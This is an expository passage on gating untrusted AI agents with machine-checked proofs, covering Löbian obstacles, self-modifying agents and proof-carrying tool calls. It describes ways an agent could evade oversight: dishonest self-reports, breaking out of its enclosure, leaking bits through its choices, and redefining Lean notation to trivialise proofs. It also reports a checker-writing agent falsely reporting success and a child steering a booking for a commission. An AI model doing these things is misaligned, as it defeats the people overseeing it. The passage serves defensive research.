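Instead of building a verifier, the parent could put its effort into a child that reports honestly on its own actions. The trouble is that a report is only as good as the child that makes it. Suppose the parent gives a proposed action an 80% chance of being safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The child says that the action is safe. By Bayes' rule, the parent should multiply the odds by

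P(the child says "safe" if the action is safe) / P(the child says "safe" if it is not)

For an honest and competent child, this ratio might be 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which would raise the odds to 76 to 1. For a child that would say whatever gets its proposal approved, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Both children say the same thing, so the parent can't tell from the statement which ratio to use. A good track record can help, but then the evidence is the record, not the statement. The record may also be a poor guide to a much more important action, since a dishonest child has reason to be honest about small things.

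A formal assurance is no better. If the child used only its own theory to prove that theory consistent, the proof would count against the theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes an action's source from the evidence for it. A digital signature can show which agent proposed a payment, but not that the payment is correct or within the rules. The paper therefore proposes that agents attach a short cryptographic proof of validity to selected actions before they run.

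### Harm that bypasses the gate

The parent can concentrate on actions because, as Tegmark and Omohundro argue, an AI's computations are dangerous to us only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. But this justifies the parent's check only if every harmful action has to go through it. A child might avoid the check by exploiting a fault in the computer it runs on to send a message without permission.

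The model that Fallenstein and Soares use allows for something like this. It includes a probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down after an action, so that the agent no longer takes its next step by observing something and choosing a response. The breakdown has its own expected utility, which counts towards the value of the action, so an action that makes a breakdown more likely can fail the target theorem. This doesn't help if the breakdown happens while the suggester is still searching, because there is no proof to check yet.

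The parent therefore has to isolate the child as well as check its proposals. This matters in Kumar and Fallenstein's implementation, which inserts the suggester's code into the same program as the verifier. The suggester must be unable to do anything except return a command and a proof. Guaranteeing this requires a claim about everything the suggester might do, which amounts to a system certificate for the enclosure. The enclosure is much easier to certify than the child, because people can design it to be simple. Relying on the child's promise not to break out wouldn't remove the problem, because that promise is another statement by the child about itself.

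### Proposals that influence their readers

A proposal can also do harm without being approved. If a person reads the child's suggestions, a rejected one might still persuade them to make a bank transfer themselves. A mechanical verifier has an advantage over a human reviewer here because it only tests whether the lines follow the rules. The parent can discard the child's explanations and delete rejected proposals unread.

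This doesn't work if the approved action is a message to a person, because the action model then has to include the message's effect on the reader. That may be manageable for a standard booking request, but nobody knows how to state all the possible effects of a long personal letter, so a parent that requires a proof should probably refuse to let the child send one.

The child can still have some influence even without free text. If eight hotels pass the check, the child's choice among them can carry three bits of information to someone who knows the code. The parent can reduce this by narrowing the options, but then it benefits less from the child's judgement.

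### Ability and motives

As with factoring, the parent can check an answer that it could not have found. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with its length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. The running time of their 300-line checker grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

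The guarantee also holds whatever the child wants, as it does for any sound gate with a safe fallback. If T is sound, the family in the hotel example would still get an expected utility (EU) of at least 0.60 even if someone replaced the child with a program that returns random symbols.

The child's motives still affect which permitted action runs. If one permitted action is worth 0.60 and another 0.95, a hostile child can always propose the first. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hoped for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The verifier and a harmless fallback are responsible for preventing destruction, but the benefit depends on the suggester, so there is still good reason to want a well-meaning child.

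### When the parent is mistaken

The verifier enforces the parent's definition of EU, including any mistakes in it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example in which an action on a file requires that the user owns it, that it is in a permitted folder and that it is more than 30 days old. The proof needs no extra axioms, but the paper warns that this does not show that people chose adequate conditions. If the action is deletion, a file could meet all three conditions and still be the only copy of someone's thesis.

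A more capable child can make this worse. Suppose the family's definition of EU relies on hotel ratings, and a few hotels have bought their ratings. A child that considers three hotels will probably not come across one of these, but a child that searches ten thousand for the highest expected utility is likely to find one, even if it means no harm. This is because the search favours hotels whose value the definition overstates.

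This is a serious objection to relying on the check alone, but it isn't a reason to rely on the child's word instead. People can read the definition, try it on past cases and correct it, and each correction applies to every later proposal. A well-meaning child that notices a bought rating can also decline to propose the hotel, since the verifier never requires it to take a permitted action.

The real drawback of checking is that the verifier may block an action that is better than the fallback. This can happen when the child is right about the action but the parent's definition undervalues it. If the parent knew that the child had better judgement and good intentions, it would do better to let the child act freely. But the parent usually doesn't know this, and the child can't establish it by saying so.

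### When the fallback is bad

"No worse than the fallback" is a weak standard if the fallback is bad. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and the fallback is to carry on. Carrying on is worth 0.05, swerving into a parked van is worth 0.10, and braking is worth 0.90. The target theorem holds for both swerving and braking, so the child may swerve. If the fallback is worth 0, every action passes. Fallenstein and Soares similarly note that if a theory proved the inequality for every action, the fallback would be the worst of all possible policies.

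This can happen even if the parent started with a good fallback. Suppose the family gives up its reservation for the proposal worth 0.72, and the better hotel then turns the family away. Doing nothing is now worth 0, so the next target theorem is EU(o, a) ≥ 0, which is true of any action the child might propose.

One remedy is to require that the action be at least as good as each of several fallbacks. For the car, these could include braking and pulling over, so a proposal to swerve into the van would fail. Another remedy is to set a minimum expected utility. Kumar and Fallenstein mention a minimum that the agent can raise over time. However, a minimum of 0.5 would be harmful in an emergency where the best action is worth 0.3 and the fallback is worth 0, because the verifier would block the best action.

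The parent can also combine the comparison with limits that don't depend on the fallback. After the better hotel has turned the family down, the comparison blocks nothing, but the limits still stop the child from spending more than 2,000 euros or sending the passport to a stranger.

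## Actions that create or rewrite another agent

When the child proposes a hotel booking, the parent can check the whole proof before the booking goes ahead. It can't do this when the child proposes to start another agent or rewrite its own code, because the effects of that action include everything the new agent will do, and the proofs the new agent will act on don't exist yet. To show that the action is safe, the child has to make a general claim about the new agent, so the action certificate must contain a system certificate.

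Suppose the travel agent proposes to start a second program, the night agent, to watch for a vacancy at a better hotel overnight. The night agent may change the family's reservation only if it first proves that the change is at least as good as keeping it. The travel agent might argue that the night agent is safe to start because it does only what it has proved to be good. But the travel agent can't carry out this argument within a consistent theory if the night agent uses the same theory, even though the argument appears sound.

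### The argument for starting the night agent

Fallenstein and Soares write the argument out for a suggester-verifier agent that creates another one. After the action a, the new agent makes an observation o′ with probability P′(o′) and responds with the action π′(o′). The expected utility is then EU′(o′, π′(o′)). With probability P′(∗), the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down instead, and the outcome is worth EU′(∗). The new agent has its own fallback policy, fallback′, and accepts proofs in a theory T′. The parent wants to derive the following in its own theory T:

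1. EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′(∗) + the sum over all o′ of P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′)). This describes what the action does.
2. If the new agent always used its fallback, the right-hand side of line 1 would be at least EU(o, fallback(o)).
3. For every o′, either T′ proves that EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)), or π′(o′) is the fallback action. This follows from the new agent's code.
4. Whatever T′ proves is true.
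5. For every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)), from lines 3 and 4.
6. EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), from lines 1, 2 and 5.

Line 6 is the target theorem. In the hotel case, keeping the reservation is worth 0.60. Suppose there is a vacancy with probability 0.30, no vacancy with probability 0.69, and a breakdown that leaves the reservation in place with probability 0.01. A night agent that always kept the reservation would give 0.60 in every case, so line 2 holds. If it moved the family to a room worth 0.80 whenever there was a vacancy, the total would be 0.66. The parent doesn't need to calculate that total, because line 5 would guarantee that it is at least 0.60.

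Line 4 is a problem if the night agent uses the parent's own theory, because T then has to prove the general principle □φ → φ for its own proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for PA, ZFC and similar theories:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Distribution: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
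- Iteration: T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, a method that goes back to Gödel gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if there is a proof of L, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by distribution.
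4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □L → □□L, by iteration.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The derivation works for any sentence φ. If T proved the principle for every sentence, it would also prove that sleeping at the railway station is at least as good as keeping the reservation. So the parent can't use line 4 to justify the night agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this Löbian obstacle for self-modifying AI in 2013.

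Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't help much. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of the theorem for bounded searches. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of length at most k. If T proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some threshold, then φ(k) has a proof of length at most k for all sufficiently large k. For a fixed k, T can prove □ₖφ → φ by checking every proof up to that length, but the number of these grows exponentially with k.

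The obstacle also applies to agents that don't search for formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions. These logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs are consistent. By Löb's theorem, they become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid this inconsistency.

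The obstacle only blocks arguments that rely on line 4, so *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in saying that it forbids full certification of a successor. Suppose the night agent adds up prices itself and refuses any booking that would take the total above 2,000 euros. The parent can prove from the code that this agent will never overspend, without assuming that anything the agent proves is true.

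### The procrastination paradox

One could add line 4 to the theory as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can construct a theory that contains ZFC and asserts that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, that theory is inconsistent. They also give an example of the bad decisions this kind of self-trust can cause.

An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or have an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

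In the earlier argument's terms, pressing the button is worth 1 and is also the fallback. Waiting is worth as much as the agent's next choice. Line 5 guarantees that this choice is at least as good as the fallback, so waiting is worth at least 1 and passes the check. Each agent in the series relies on the next one to press the button, and none of them ever does.

An agent that uses ZFC can't prove line 5, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox. They report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has the paradox in almost the same form. A deadline would prevent the endless delay in this example, but it wouldn't make the self-trusting theory consistent.

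### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code once its internal proof searcher has shown that the rewrite raises expected utility. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the machine may rewrite even the proof searcher.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies here too, because a Gödel machine can't prove that a new machine with the same theory is consistent. They also argue that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than none, which it must do before rewriting itself. It can't rule out that its present theory is inconsistent, in which case it could later accept any proposal and might by luck accept the best possible one.

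*The Self-Improvement Problem* points out that even without this difficulty, the machine would miss infinitely many good rewrites, because its gate is sound but not complete. Some of these are rewrites whose effect depends on the gate's own decision. For example, a rewrite could make the system worse if the gate accepts it but be an improvement if the gate refuses it. A sound gate has to refuse it, and so misses an improvement.

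More recent systems use other evidence instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that have modified themselves and evaluates them on benchmarks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate that each change improves results on a specified evaluation, and it limits the total risk over the whole series of changes. A total risk of 5%, for example, could be split into 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on. This method is practical for noisy learning systems, but the certificate covers only what the evaluation measures. A change could raise a benchmark score and also remove a safeguard that the benchmark never tests.

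### Chains of theories

The argument for the night agent does work if the parent's theory is stronger than the night agent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A parent that uses T₇ can then prove line 4 for a new agent that uses T₆. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set.

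The drawback is that each new agent has a weaker theory than the one before it. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches ZFC and has to stop. Starting with T₁₀₀ only postpones this, since an agent that rewrote itself every week would still reach ZFC in less than two years.

An agent could avoid running out of theories if the sequence went up instead of down. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an ascending sequence of consistent theories, but an agent using it would have to believe that ordinary set theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves that certain theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true. An agent can move up this sequence indefinitely.

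The sequence works only for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a finite calculation can determine whether ψ(ℓ) is true for each number ℓ. In a computable environment, ψ(ℓ) could be "the AI has not destroyed the world by time ℓ". The claim that the button will be pressed at some time doesn't have this form, so the sequence doesn't allow the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox.

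Fallenstein and Soares show that expected utility over an endless future can be put in this form if later utilities count for less. For any two dates, the action's utility up to the first date, plus the most that could follow, must be at least the fallback's utility up to the second date. If the utilities and discount factors are computable fractions, each comparison is a finite calculation. The new target theorem is that all of these comparisons hold.

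### Model polymorphism

Another approach, called model polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining rewrites unspecified. Kumar described it to Creighton as proving an action safe for an arbitrary number of steps. Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate it with an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The present version installs v only if it receives a proof of

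for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

If such a proof exists, the reflection principle gives a slightly weaker conclusion:

for every t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the proof did. However, the present version is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it can install is safe for t updates, so C(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, present version) also holds. Once someone has verified how the present version behaves before any update, C(t) → Safe(t, present version) holds for every t, which is what the system requires of the next version. The extra update offsets the extra cardinal, so the same argument works at every replacement.

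This removes the limit of seven rewrites, but somebody still has to accept C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that C(t) holds for every t if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal. Set theorists use such assumptions, but here a family would have to rely on one to trust a program that changes hotel reservations.

### What the HOL4 and Botworld projects built

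Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principle and model polymorphism in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that everything provable in the inner copy of the logic is true in every model of that copy. The new software, about 1,800 lines of code, constructs a model in which a given sentence of the inner copy means the same as its counterpart in the outer logic. If the sentence is provable in the inner copy, it is true in that model, so its counterpart is also true.

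*New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the project ran into difficulties the earlier theory had not revealed. The most important came from a feature of higher-order logic that lets one definition apply to many types of object. The project produced tools for reasoning about systems that replace themselves, but had not yet built such a system.

Kumar and Fallenstein received a grant for the next project, which was set in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, program and destroy other robots. The task was to build a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot with the same suggester-verifier architecture.

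They didn't finish it. By 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld and a design for the agent, but they had only partly proved the design correct, and the library for model polymorphism was unfinished. One difficulty was that the suggester's proofs had to include a copy of Botworld, a utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, and the reflection software slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. Kumar estimated that a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. In 2019 he told Creighton that the team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype would require.

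The estimate dates from when people wrote such proofs largely by hand. In Rinard's compiler experiments, a coding agent wrote thousands of lines of proof in less than ten hours. The engineering might therefore take much less work now, though the assumptions about large cardinals would be the same.

### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Research on tiling asks when an agent that could change its important properties would choose to keep them. The name comes from the way a tile repeats across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of acting on proofs, because Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they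 would face.

An agent that chooses its responses to all situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on how it behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. It can achieve anything a self-modification could by choosing the right responses directly. But it has to work out its whole future behaviour in advance, which is unrealistic for a capable agent.

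A more realistic agent chooses each response when the situation arises. This can go wrong if its choices need to be coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 if both choices are green and $5 if both are red. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, even though choosing green twice would earn more. An agent with this problem would have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

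Demski and colleagues prove that the second kind of agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification either, but only by assuming that such problems don't arise. They also assume that a self-modification changes the agent's response to just one situation and can't trigger further modifications. Their strongest assumption is that the agent can judge the value of its future best choice without knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

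*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. Under further conditions on how the agent learns, the average error goes to zero over time. However, the average can go to zero even if the agent makes large errors in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, any one of which could lead it to remove a safeguard.

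These theorems also concern only the agent's preferences about itself, so they don't show that its other actions are safe. A harmful agent that met all the assumptions would have no reason to change itself either. The theorems could help a parent agent that already has good evidence about its child and wants that evidence to remain relevant.

### Keeping the gate in place

The parent can avoid most of this by not letting the new agent act on its own proofs. Instead, the night agent sends each proposed reservation change, with a proof, to the same gate that checks the travel agent's proposals. The parent replays each proof when it arrives, so it never needs line 4.

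The guarantee for a single untrusted child behind a gate then extends to every agent that child creates. The budget limit becomes an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it, no matter how many times the agents rewrite themselves.

The parent therefore has a much simpler check to make before it starts the night agent. The night agent must have no way to affect the reservations except through the gate, and starting it must leave the gate unchanged. If the travel agent proposes to run the night agent on a rented server with its own access to the family's bank account, the night agent's actions won't pass through the gate. The parent should then refuse unless it has a system certificate for the night agent.

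Fallenstein and Kumar describe a similar rule for an operating system that replaces itself. Each new version must come with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a direct code comparison must confirm that the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, is unchanged. The designers then have to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions.

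*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a small working system of this kind. A proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a modification and supplies evidence for it. The modification takes effect only after the gate checks the evidence. In the main example, the system being modified is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), and the evidence is a proof in Lean.

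A modification may extend the interpreter but must preserve its existing behaviour. One proposal gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) produces 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The gate accepts it because existing expressions such as (+ 1 2) still produce 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would produce 6. The gate rejects it because there is no valid proof that it preserves existing behaviour. Since each accepted change preserves earlier behaviour, any series of them does too, and nobody has to predict the next proposal.

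### What a fixed gate costs

The gate has to keep up with all the agents that the child creates. If the travel agent starts 1,000 helpers that each propose one action per second, and a check takes a hundredth of a second, the gate has ten seconds of checking to do every second. Running several checkers at the same time helps only when the actions don't affect one another. Suppose the family has committed 900 euros and two helpers each propose a 900-euro room at once. Each obligation is 900 + 900 ≤ 2000, which is true, but together the bookings would bring the total to 2,700 euros. The gate has to decide on one proposal and update the total before it checks the other.

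The new agents also have less freedom. If a room becomes available at three in the morning and the night agent can't find a proof in time, the family loses the room. An agent that works without a connection needs its own copy of the gate, and the parent has to make sure nobody tampers with the copy. A gate also has to keep running for as long as the agents do, whereas a trustworthy system certificate would let the parent hand over the task and leave.

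A gate that enforces only limits also can't make an agent finish its work. If the family needs something done by a certain date, the fallback should include it. For example, the gate could submit the standard visa application itself if no better proposal has passed by Friday at noon.

### Changing the gate

Somebody will eventually want to improve the gate, perhaps because its checker is slow. If the child may replace the checker with any program that it proves sound, the Löbian obstacle returns, because T can't prove the general claim that a checker for T accepts only true statements.

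Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that lets a user replace its entire proof checker. The user must first prove that everything provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one. The old checker doesn't have to establish that its own theorems are true. The replacement can be much faster, but it can't prove anything new. They also suggest a more demanding alternative, a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow stronger theories but would need the reflection principle and its large cardinals.

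Amin allows changes to the gate's policy, the rule for which modifications the gate admits. The interpreter is part of a tower in which each level runs the one below. Each gate's policy is stored one level up, and any proposed change to it must pass the next gate in the tower. The Lean checker still verifies the proofs.

The protection this gives depends on the higher policies. If the upper gate allows only stricter policies below it, the lower gate will always refuse the proposal to double every number. If the upper gate also allows looser policies, an agent can propose a policy that admits any change, and then propose the doubling. Both proposals would pass with valid proofs, because each satisfies the policy in force at the time. The parent therefore has to keep at least one policy that the agents can't change, or require every replacement to preserve the original safety property.

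## Proofs attached to each tool call

A gate that replays proofs needs an exact procedure for turning each proposed action into a statement to prove. In the 1990s, computer scientists developed such a procedure for one kind of action, running a program from an untrusted source. In *Proof-carrying code*, Necula (1997) proposed that the program's producer supply a proof that it is safe, while the recipient defines "safe" and checks the proof.

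### Proof-carrying code

The method has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It states which operations a program may perform and under what conditions, and what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer computes, from the program's code, a condition which guarantees that the program obeys the policy. It then proves this condition.
3. The recipient computes the condition again from the code it has received, and checks the proof against it.
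4. If the proof is valid, the recipient runs the program as often as it likes without checking it again.

The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether somebody altered it on the way. Altering the code usually changes the condition that must be proved, so the old proof no longer fits. Necula points out that if someone alters both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

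Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried the method on programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, the part with access to all of the machine's memory. In one example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user process. Each entry has a tag at address p and a data word at p + 8. The user's program may read both but may change the data only if the tag is not 0.

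Their program adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it. To compute the condition for this program, the kernel works from the last instruction back to the first and collects a requirement for every read and write. The result has two parts, which must hold for every address p that the kernel may supply and for any contents of memory:

- The policy allows the program to read p and p + 8.
- If the tag at p is not 0, the policy allows the program to write to p + 8.

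Both follow from the policy, with one complication. The program adds 8 to p to find the tag and later subtracts 8 again, so the proof has to show that the result is p even though the processor's arithmetic wraps round at 2⁶⁴. The kernel took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof. If the programmer had forgotten to test the tag, the second part would have required permission to write to p + 8 whatever the tag was. That doesn't follow from the policy, so the producer could not have proved it.

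The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. Necula and Lee wrote four, with between 8 and 47 instructions each, and the proofs took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to check. Their prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it didn't need human help, thousands of times as long as checking one. The filters then ran without safety checks, which made them about ten times as fast as filters for the BSD Packet Filter, a common system that interprets and checks each instruction. One filter had saved as much time as its proof took to check after 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the network they measured.

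These filters have no loops. For a program with a loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant. Necula's example is a program that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that, at the top of the loop, one register holds a valid list (the part still to be added) and another holds an integer. The proof shows that this is true when the loop begins, and that if it is true at the start of one pass, it is true at the start of the next. By induction, it is true at the start of every pass, however long the list is.

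A packet filter's proof covers every packet the filter will ever receive. This system certificate is feasible because the filter is only a few dozen instructions long. Nobody can do the same for a large AI agent, but the agent works in a loop, looking at the situation, proposing an action, and looking again. The parent can choose an invariant for this loop without knowing how the child picks its actions, and on each pass the child can prove that its next action preserves the invariant. Proof-Carrying Contracts, the framework that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, works this way.

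### States, action models and obligations

The framework represents everything that matters to the contract as a state s. In the travel case, the state records the total committed so far, who has received the passport, the bookings, the hotels' ratings, whether the consulate has granted the visa, and the time. The invariant is the constraint C, a condition on states. For the travel contract, C(s) combines the family's limits on the budget, the passport and the hotels.

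The child may not see the whole state. It sees View(s), which in this case leaves out the contents of the passport.

An action a is a call to one of the contract's tools with a particular input, such as "book a room at Hotel Aurora for the first night at no more than 900 euros". Its action model is a relation D(a, s, s′), which holds if an action that starts from state s may pass through or end in state s′. The model must include changes that other people cause in the meantime, such as a hotel cancelling an earlier booking. It may allow outcomes that never occur in practice, but the guarantee fails if it leaves out one that can occur.

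An action is admissible in s if the model allows at least one outcome and every outcome it allows satisfies C. With ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every" and ∧ for "and":

Adm(a, s) = ∃s′ D(a, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(a, s, s′) → C(s′))

Since the child knows only a view v, it has to prove that the action is admissible in every state that it can't rule out. These are the states that look like v and satisfy C:

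Obl(a, v) = ∀s ((View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → Adm(a, s))

Here s ranges over states in which the contract is in force. Obl(a, v) is the obligation for action a. The child may assume C(s) because the gate has kept C true so far, so the child doesn't have to justify its earlier actions again or prove anything about its later ones.

Because the model includes intermediate states, an action can fail even if its final state would be acceptable. Suppose the contract has a tool for swapping rooms, and cancelling a room frees its share of the budget. The family has committed 1,500 euros, 900 of them for one room, and the child wants to swap that room for another at 700. If the tool books the new room before it cancels the old one, the total rises to 2,200 euros before it falls to 1,300, so the obligation is false. A tool that cancelled first would stay within the budget, but the family might lose both rooms.

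### A booking with an uncertain fee

In Ciliberto and colleagues' contract, the amount of a booking already includes any fees. Suppose instead that a hotel may add a fee of up to 5%, and nobody knows the exact fee in advance. The child can see that the family has committed 900 euros, and proposes to book a second night for q euros at a hotel with a recorded rating of 8.

The action model says that the new total may be anything from 900 euros, if the booking fails, to 900 + 1.05q. For q = 1,000 the child can prove the obligation as follows:

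1. The total in s is 900, because View(s) shows it.
2. If the booking fails, the state stays as it was, so the model allows at least one outcome.
3. In every outcome, the total is at most 900 + 1.05 × 1,000 = 1,950, from the model.
4. In every outcome, the total is at most 2,000, because 1,950 ≤ 2,000.
5. The booking doesn't send the passport to anyone and the hotel's rating is at least 7, so the other two parts of C also hold.

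The gate accepts this proof. For q = 1,050, the total can reach 900 + 1,102.50 = 2,002.50 euros, so the obligation is false and the gate blocks the booking. It does so even though the total would be only 1,950 euros if the hotel charged no fee. The highest price that passes is 1,047.61 euros.

The child's view also affects which actions pass. Suppose the child could see only that the total was between 900 and 950 euros. A booking at 1,000 would still pass, because even from 950 it couldn't take the total above 2,000. A booking at 1,010 would fail, because from 950 it could take the total to 2,010.50. The true total is 900, so the booking could take it no higher than 1,960.50. But the child can't prove that the total is 900. A parent that hides information from the child should therefore expect the gate to refuse more harmless actions.

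### Why the model must allow an outcome

The first half of the definition of Adm(a, s) requires at least one outcome. Without this requirement, an action for which the model allows no outcome would pass automatically, because "every outcome satisfies C" is true when there are no outcomes.

Such cases can arise because a model doesn't cover some inputs or starting states. Ciliberto and colleagues also create them on purpose, to attach a precondition to a tool. The gate holds the travel agency's 300-euro payment in escrow until the work is done. The child can call a tool named "settle" to release it. The model for this tool allows an outcome only if the goal holds, meaning that the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights have confirmed bookings. If the child calls the tool too early, it can't prove that an outcome exists, so the gate keeps the money. Without the first half of the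 definition, the same early call would satisfy the obligation and the agency would get paid for an unfinished trip.

Proving that the model allows an outcome doesn't show that the action will finish, because the outcome may be a state partway through a call that never returns.

### One call through the gate

Ciliberto and colleagues call their gate the Airlock. It handles a call like this:

1. The gate reads the state and publishes the child's view of it, numbered k.
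2. The child submits a request with five parts: the tool, the input, the number of the view it relied on, an allowance n (explained below) and a proof.
3. The gate works out the obligation from the contract, the action models and the recorded view. It starts the checker in a separate process.
4. While the checker runs, the gate continues with its own control steps. In each one it may wait, correct something or close the contract. It publishes a new view after each step.
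5. If the checker accepts the proof, and the gate has taken no more than n control steps since the view the child relied on, the gate runs the call. Otherwise the call doesn't run.
6. After the call, the gate takes another control step and publishes a new view.

Three rules keep a valid proof from authorising the wrong call. The gate accepts only requests based on a view that it published after the child's last call, which stops two helpers from both booking against the same total. Each proof also authorises only one call. Otherwise the child could prove that a 500-euro booking is safe when the total is 900 and use the proof three times, which with fees could take the total to 2,475 euros. Finally, the gate must run exactly the tool and input that appear in the obligation, because a proof that a 500-euro booking is safe doesn't show that a 5,000-euro booking is.

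The child must not be able to influence how the gate interprets the obligation, either. Proof languages let users define their own notation, so the child could define notation that replaces the obligation with "True", which is trivial to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have exploited notation in this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Their remedy is to build the obligation directly in the internal language of Lean's checker, where the child's notation has no effect.

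The code around a correct checker can also go wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote formally verified programs to check the answers of untrusted solvers. One checker passed verification even though its reporting code could print the wrong verdict. In another case, the agent's own validation reported complete success while its formal rules allowed a spurious proof. Independent review and testing found these faults. A parent can reduce the risk of a faulty checker by running several that were written separately and requiring all of them to accept. The combination is sound if at least one checker is, provided that they all check the same statement and the gate combines their verdicts correctly.

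Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the gate with a child that tries to cheat. The agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, so the child first tries to book a room there for 260 euros. The gate blocks the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating. Under the contract, an AI model with a fixed prompt assigns ratings, and both sides chose the model and prompt when they signed. The child asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same 5, because the contract records and reuses the first answer. The child then settles for Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8.

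Later, an email claiming to be from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to a new address. The child tries to send it, and the gate refuses because the address isn't the consulate's. The gate can't detect the commission or the fraudulent email, but in both cases the child needed to prove something false.

### When the world changes during the check

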